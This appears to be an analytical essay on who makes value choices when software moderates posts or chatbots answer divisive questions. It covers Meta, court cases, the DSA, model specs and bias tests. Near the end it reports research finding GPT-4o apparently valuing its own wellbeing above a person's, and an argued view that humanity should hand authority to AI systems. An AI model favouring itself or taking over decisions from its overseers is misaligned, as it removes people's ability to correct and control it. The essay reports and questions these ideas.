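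Meta said in December 2025 that language models were better than its existing software and reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. It planned to move to such models over the next few years and use less human review where automation was easy. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits the models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 per cent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in mid-2026. Whether an account is impersonating a celebrity is mainly a factual question, and nudity is fairly easy to define. Neither result shows how well a model would apply a rule on hateful speech, where reviewers disagree.

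Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how much violating content remains, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If one model removes hateful posts and a similar model estimates how many are left, both may miss the same posts, which would make the published figure too low.

### Meta changes its mind in public

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would remove less content. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship, often for political reasons, and said that Meta's filters made too many mistakes. The company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. For less serious violations, it would wait for someone to report a post instead of searching automatically.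 It would also require higher confidence before its software removed anything.

Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful material in exchange for removing fewer innocent posts. He stated this value choice publicly instead of hiding it in an automated system, but he did not publish the old or new thresholds.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2025) praised Meta's changes in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had recognised the mistakes of automated flagging, some of which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025). But it objected that Meta was applying its new standard selectively, in ways that allowed more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

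Meta's later figures mostly moved as Zuckerberg had predicted. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By August, Meta had reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 per cent. It also said that the changes made to reduce mistakes had made violent and graphic content more common on Facebook. In the invented example, moving the threshold from 70 to 90 per cent likewise cuts wrongful removals by 75 per cent and raises missed violations by the same percentage.

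A company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals, as Social Media Today pointed out. The share of removals that are correct is a better measure of accuracy. Meta first published a global figure for the third quarter of 2025, when it was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91 and 92 per cent, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. Without a global figure from before the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in mistakes came from better judgement and how much from removing less.

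These percentages also depend on the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people check samples of removed posts against the company's own policies. When Meta permits an insult it used to forbid, removing that insult counts as a mistake and leaving it up no longer does. The figures can show whether Meta follows its rule on hateful speech, but not whether the rule is good.

### Handing decisions to a board or a crowd

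Meta has two other ways of moving divisive decisions away from its managers. One is the Oversight Board, a panel of outside members that Meta set up in 2020 to review selected decisions. Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its broader recommendations. The Board publishes its reasons, and Meta replies publicly to every recommendation. By the end of 2025, Meta had answered 326 recommendations and committed to carrying out, or exploring the feasibility of, 80 per cent of them. A promise to explore feasibility commits Meta to little, but because the promise is public, anyone can ask what came of it.

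In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily and without saying publicly what checks it had made on their human rights effects, a criticism no classifier could have made. Someone must therefore still give reasons when the Board takes a case, but it takes few cases.

Community Notes, a system that Meta adapted from X (formerly Twitter), replaced the American fact-checkers. Users write short notes that correct or add to a post, and other users rate them. X's published method, which Meta took as its starting point, fits a model to the ratings. In simplified form:

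rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers raters' viewpoints from patterns in their ratings. When one side likes a note and the other dislikes it, the software attributes the ratings to viewpoint, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when people who usually disagree both like the note. X generally shows a note to everyone once its score reaches 0.4.

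Readers can dispute a note that appears because its writer has to point to evidence, but nobody has to explain why a note doesn't appear. The raters are anonymous, and the managers who chose the formula and the 0.4 threshold didn't consider that particular note. Requiring agreement also works better for factual claims than for contested value questions, on which each side is likely to reject the other's notes. Notes only add information, so Meta still has to decide which hateful posts to remove.

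### Has anyone made a choice?

American law gives companies a reason to insist that people are making these decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the challenge to the Florida and Texas laws, the Supreme Court said that platforms make expressive choices, protected by the First Amendment, when they use their own guidelines to select and arrange posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

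Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but had doubts about automation. She wrote that if people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and create an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice, and the Constitution protects that choice even if nobody checks each deletion. She then considered owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it only to remove anything "hateful". She left open whether a human being has chosen to exclude any particular view if a language model works out what "hateful" means. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that she was one of only five justices who joined the whole majority opinion, so her doubts could decide a later case.

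Responsibility may depend on how much the owners decided themselves. If they gave the model ten pages of definitions and examples, they made most of the choices. If they wrote only the word "hateful", they chose to exclude hateful posts, but the model determined whether calling a religion false is hateful. Testing the model on sample posts and approving the results would make its decisions more their own.

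It is easier to show that a model's owners are responsible for its decisions than that they expressed anything through them. McMahon held that ChatGPT's classifications belonged to the government that adopted them. A company could likewise be responsible for what its model removes without having expressed a view, just as a manufacturer can be responsible for a fire caused by its toaster.

In its continuing case with NetChoice, a trade association for the platforms, Florida (2026) argued that automated systems mostly show people whatever will keep them engaged, and often fail to carry out the companies' policies. It cited Meta's January 2025 admission of mistakes. NetChoice (2026) answered that people write the policies that shape what the algorithms show. In its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida agreed with NetChoice that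 the First Amendment applies when people and algorithms both select posts. But the court thought a platform that mainly aims to keep users engaged might be open to more regulation, and it sent the case to trial.

The court also noticed a tension between Florida's law, which punishes platforms for applying their standards inconsistently, and the claim by the state's lawyers that the platforms made no expressive choices.

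Companies have reasons to argue that selecting posts is their own expression when they claim First Amendment protection, but that a harmful post was somebody else's when they are sued over it. The second argument relies on Section 230, part of a 1996 law that generally shields them from lawsuits over what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech, Section 230 does not cover them.

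Meta (2026), in a petition to the Supreme Court, claims that arranging other people's posts is its own speech but that the posts themselves are not. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, argues that the two claims are compatible because arranging posts doesn't turn each one into the platform's own speech. He is right, since a newspaper can choose which letters to print without having written them.

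A company contradicts itself when it tells the public that an algorithm was to blame, as Facebook did over its advertising categories, but tells a court that people made the choice. Barrett's question makes this riskier, because the less a company's staff decide, the weaker its claim to constitutional protection. This gives the company a reason to write detailed policies and publicly take responsibility for them.

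### Europe's duty to give reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, whether or not they think those decisions express anything. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the law or company rule applied, the facts relied on, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Under Article 20, larger platforms can't leave decisions on complaints to software alone.

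Florida's law also required platforms to explain removals. A federal appeals court thought this requirement was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court later set that ruling aside. An American company may therefore have to explain a removal to a user in France but not to one in Florida.

Platforms send the statements explaining their moderation decisions in Europe, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. In the database's early months, nearly all entries cited a breach of the company's own terms rather than illegal content, so the company had usually written the disputed rule. The entries record whether software found the post and whether it made the decision, but not the score the software gave the post or the threshold for removal.

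Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rates. These figures help a regulator more than they help the user in Lyon. She can learn that software judged her post hateful and have a person review it, but she has no right to learn whether the threshold was 70 or 90 per cent, or why the company chose it. The Commission can require the largest platforms to explain how their systems work, so its officials could ask on her behalf.

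## Who decides what a chatbot says on divisive questions?

Social media companies choose among posts that other people wrote, but the maker of a chatbot trains the system that writes the answer. When a user asks whether abortion should be legal or how many immigrants a country should admit, the chatbot has to say something or decline. Its maker has five main options:

| What the chatbot does | Who has decided | Who can object |
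|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Whoever listed the forbidden subjects | Users, though they have no answer to dispute |
| Presents several sides | Whoever chose which views to include | Anyone who finds their view missing or distorted |
| Follows a written company position | The staff who wrote and approved it | Anyone who reads it, if the company publishes it |
| Uses its own judgement | Nobody in particular, though its trainers shaped it | People with the means to test it many times |
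| Follows a sample of the public | The respondents, and whoever wrote the questions | People outside the sample |

A company whose chatbot refuses to discuss abortion but will discuss gun control has taken a view on which subject is too sensitive, even though refusing looks neutral. Presenting several sides also requires someone to decide which questions are still open. Many Americans in 1850 would have demanded a balanced answer about slavery, which few people would want today.

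### The rules OpenAI writes down

Since 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the applications they build within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

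Some of the rules are fixed, such as those against helping to cause a catastrophe, while others are defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists objectivity among the defaults that a developer or user can override, but only with an explicit instruction. A campaign group could therefore build an app that argues for one side on abortion, and its users might never see the instruction. OpenAI promises not to use such instructions to slant ChatGPT itself.

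Even a rule against judging users can favor one side of a dispute. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification. OpenAI regards this as respect for intellectual freedom, but a public health campaigner might call it indifference to deaths from smoking.

OpenAI argues that even a very clever model would need detailed rules for its behaviour, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Similarly, a more accurate risk score for bail decisions doesn't settle where a county should set the threshold. If a chatbot's only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would also have no way to debate what it should refuse.

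The October 2026 revision also warns against a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants or what a future society should choose. OpenAI says such a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may warn him that he could regret it but should not treat its guess about his later feelings as his decision.

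Yet OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. If he is right, the model's training will settle many of those cases in ways nobody has written down.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve them. Outsiders can send comments, and OpenAI says it has made many changes in response, but it doesn't have to accept them. OpenAI also says its contributors often reach consensus once they state a trade-off precisely. That is a good reason to write trade-offs down, but the employees of one company probably disagree about less than the public does. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution supplemented by case law. However, citizens can ask a court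 to enforce a constitution against the government, whereas OpenAI both writes the Spec and decides what it means.

### Anthropic's preference for judgement

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot, Claude, which it uses in training and calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks OpenAI's latest revision may have widened the difference.

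Anthropic gives Claude guidance on political disputes rather than relying only on its judgement. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side. By default, Claude should give balanced information and not volunteer opinions on the most heated issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic gives the ethics of abortion as an example. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it. Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust the default.

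Both companies have therefore decided in writing that their chatbots should not normally take a side on abortion. A person who thinks abortion is murder could object that a balanced answer treats murder as an open question. Someone who thinks a ban violates a basic right could make a similar complaint. They can both write to the company, but they have no independent body to appeal to.

Written guidance helps less when nobody notices that a question is political. If an agency asks a model to approve "reasonable" hardship requests, the model has to decide how much hardship is enough, and a rule about keeping opinions private won't help it do that.

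### How the companies measure balance

Anthropic tests political even-handedness with pairs of requests from opposing sides. One might ask for an argument in favour of stricter gun laws and the other for an argument against them. According to eWeek's article *Anthropic*, the company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had AI models grade the answers in three ways:

- even-handedness, meaning that both requests get equally detailed and engaged answers;
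- opposing perspectives, meaning that an answer acknowledges counterarguments;
- refusals, meaning that the model avoids the request.

In the results from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent on even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the results show that a model's ranking depends on the measure. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 28 per cent of its answers, and Llama 4 did so in 31 per cent. Someone who thought that a fair answer must mention the other side would therefore rank Llama 4 slightly above Sonnet 4.5.

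The graders also disagreed, most of all about Llama 4, when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment depends on whether fairness is about tone or about how much help each side gets.

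OpenAI's test from October 2025 looks for different faults. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics and measured bias along five axes, including presenting political opinions as the model's own, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* criticises OpenAI for never defining bias. OpenAI does offer what it calls an operational definition, but this amounts to a list of behaviours it wants to avoid. The low figure shows that ChatGPT seldom did those things, which may not convince people who define bias differently.

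Someone also has to choose the topics and decide which two positions represent each debate. A test on healthcare might compare a Democrat's view with a Republican's, and a British user could consider both right-wing. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If a test pairs a request for evidence that vaccines cause autism with a request for evidence that they don't, equally persuasive answers would mislead people. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that there is no agreed definition of political bias in AI, and that models built for factual accuracy can look biased when the facts favour one side. A company can publish its prompts and scoring method so that outsiders can dispute them, but the data alone can't determine what counts as balance.

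### When the government defines neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and not to favour ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

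The order was partly a response to real errors. In 2024, Google's image generator drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers after the company tried to make its pictures more diverse. Even many supporters of diversity thought the results were absurd. But the order does more than address factual errors. It calls diversity policies a dogma, which takes a side in a current political dispute. Its wording would also cover right-wing dogmas, but it names none.

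The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025. Agencies have to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. They can also ask vendors for documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way for users to report bad answers. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract. This applies the order more mildly than having officials grade answers about abortion, and it leaves vendors to define much of what the principles mean.

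In August 2025 campaigners led by Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation, asked the budget office to bar Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from government. They argued that Grok's record of offensive and ideological answers broke Trump's own neutrality rules. The following month, the government agreed a deal to supply Grok to agencies.

The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company that sells the same model to everyone has a reason to adjust it for everyone. Axios reports that technology companies were changing their policies in response to Republican complaints before Trump signed the order. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness while the administration was intensifying its campaign. The timing doesn't prove that pressure caused the work, and Anthropic had other reasons for it. In a later post about elections, Anthropic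 says it rewards Claude in training for treating different political viewpoints with equal depth, and that it wants people to reach their own conclusions.

Unlike a company, a government that defines neutrality is at least accountable to voters. But some of a chatbot's political answers are about government officials, so a party in power could use its definition to discourage criticism of itself. Citizens who disliked the result would have to wait for an election.

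### Asking a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to invite about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The sample roughly matched the country's adults in age, sex, income and region. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it, then trained a similar model on its own constitution for comparison. It called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

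About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful. The public's model showed less bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype, but the two models reflected similar political views.

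The voting software sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote differently, and Anthropic kept statements that both groups supported. Participants disagreed, for instance, about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so no rule on that question went into the constitution. The method was good at finding shared values, but it left out many contested value questions. Anthropic's staff also influenced the result by removing duplicate and irrelevant statements and rewriting others to suit the training method.

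The experiment had a small effect on a real product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research about respecting disability rights. OpenAI ran its own exercise, which it calls collective alignment, in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their judgements with its Model Spec, and adopted some but not all of the changes they suggested. In both cases the company chose the participants and kept the final decision, whereas patients and donors' families hold seats on the board that makes the American organ allocation rules.

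### Rankings nobody chose

A company can publish its rules and still not know what values its model has learned. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, investigated this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries. They asked each question again with the outcomes in reverse order, then looked for a set of values, or utilities, that would explain the answers.

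The answers of larger models were more consistent, so a single ranking explained them better. To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each country, in which the value of saving N people is

value = a × ln(N) + b

The method scores saving N people in a country as a ln(N) + b, where a is how much the number of people matters and b is how much the model favours that country. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, saving one person there is worth as much as saving ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Nobody at OpenAI had announced either ranking, and very probably nobody had wanted them.

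These exchange rates can exaggerate a model's preferences, because a slight preference for one country can produce an enormous ratio when the model gives little weight to the number of people saved. Suppose a is only 0.2 and b is 0.46 higher for the first country. The exchange rate is then ten to one, since e^(0.46/0.2) is about 10. Yet with a typical amount of randomness in its answers (a standard deviation of 1 for each outcome), the model would choose to save one person in the first country over one in the second only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it had no preference.

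The form of the question also matters. A model that has to pick one of two options can't answer that the lives have equal value. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in how researchers ask can greatly alter models' apparent preferences. Survey answers also don't show how a model would behave if a hospital asked it to rank real patients, since it might refuse or follow the hospital's policy.

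The critics have weakened the claim that GPT-4o held a stable view about Japanese and American lives. They haven't shown that models are neutral, and inconsistency would also be a problem. If the model's ranking of two patients depends on whose name comes first, neither the hospital nor OpenAI has chosen that ranking, and no one could justify it to the patient ranked lower. To find out whether the model does this, a hospital would have to test it on the hospital's own cases, in the format it planned to use.

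Mazeika and colleagues proposed retraining models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and found that this reduced political bias in one model. But a language model simulated the citizens in their assembly. Real people would have been slower and more expensive, but they could have explained their votes and objected to the result.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 AI executives argued publicly about a much larger delegation, to superintelligent systems that would far exceed human ability. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the force directing society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition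 that it is inevitable." He didn't mean that everyone wanted it. OpenAI published Ball's essay adapted from the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems once that was safe. As Mills describes the argument, refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical if it can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the cars are safer than human drivers.

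Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he told The New York Times that people would really want to hand over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their assessment of what makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

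Executives at rival companies had already spoken against giving up control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

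Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security was worth giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions would not justify it. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

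Amodei's main complaint was that Axios had confused an AI that governs society, which he opposes, with one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks more automation of such tasks is often desirable and will save many lives. He also thinks companies may need to slow or stop some automation, for example when it threatens jobs or when AI develops its own successors without enough supervision. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products.

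All of these executives sell AI, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only the week before. Their stated positions are closer than the argument suggests, since each wants to automate more work and says people should stay in charge. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went a little further, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there is reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

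Amodei's distinction works well for a cancer drug, because nearly everyone agrees on what the drug should do. It works less well for his example of a self-driving car. The car is completing a task, but a company whose cars all leave cyclists the same amount of room has also set a policy for everyone on those roads. Similarly, an AI that ranked patients for ventilators would be completing a life-critical task while also deciding whether age should count against them.

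The scale of a system's work and the public's power to change its objective may matter more than whether the work is called a task. If an AI ranks patients under a published rule that a health service can amend after complaints, people still control the rule. If the AI also chooses the rule, it governs those patients, even if the hospital bought it as a scheduling tool. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes implies that people should choose the rule. None of the executives said which body should choose it or how a patient could challenge the decision.
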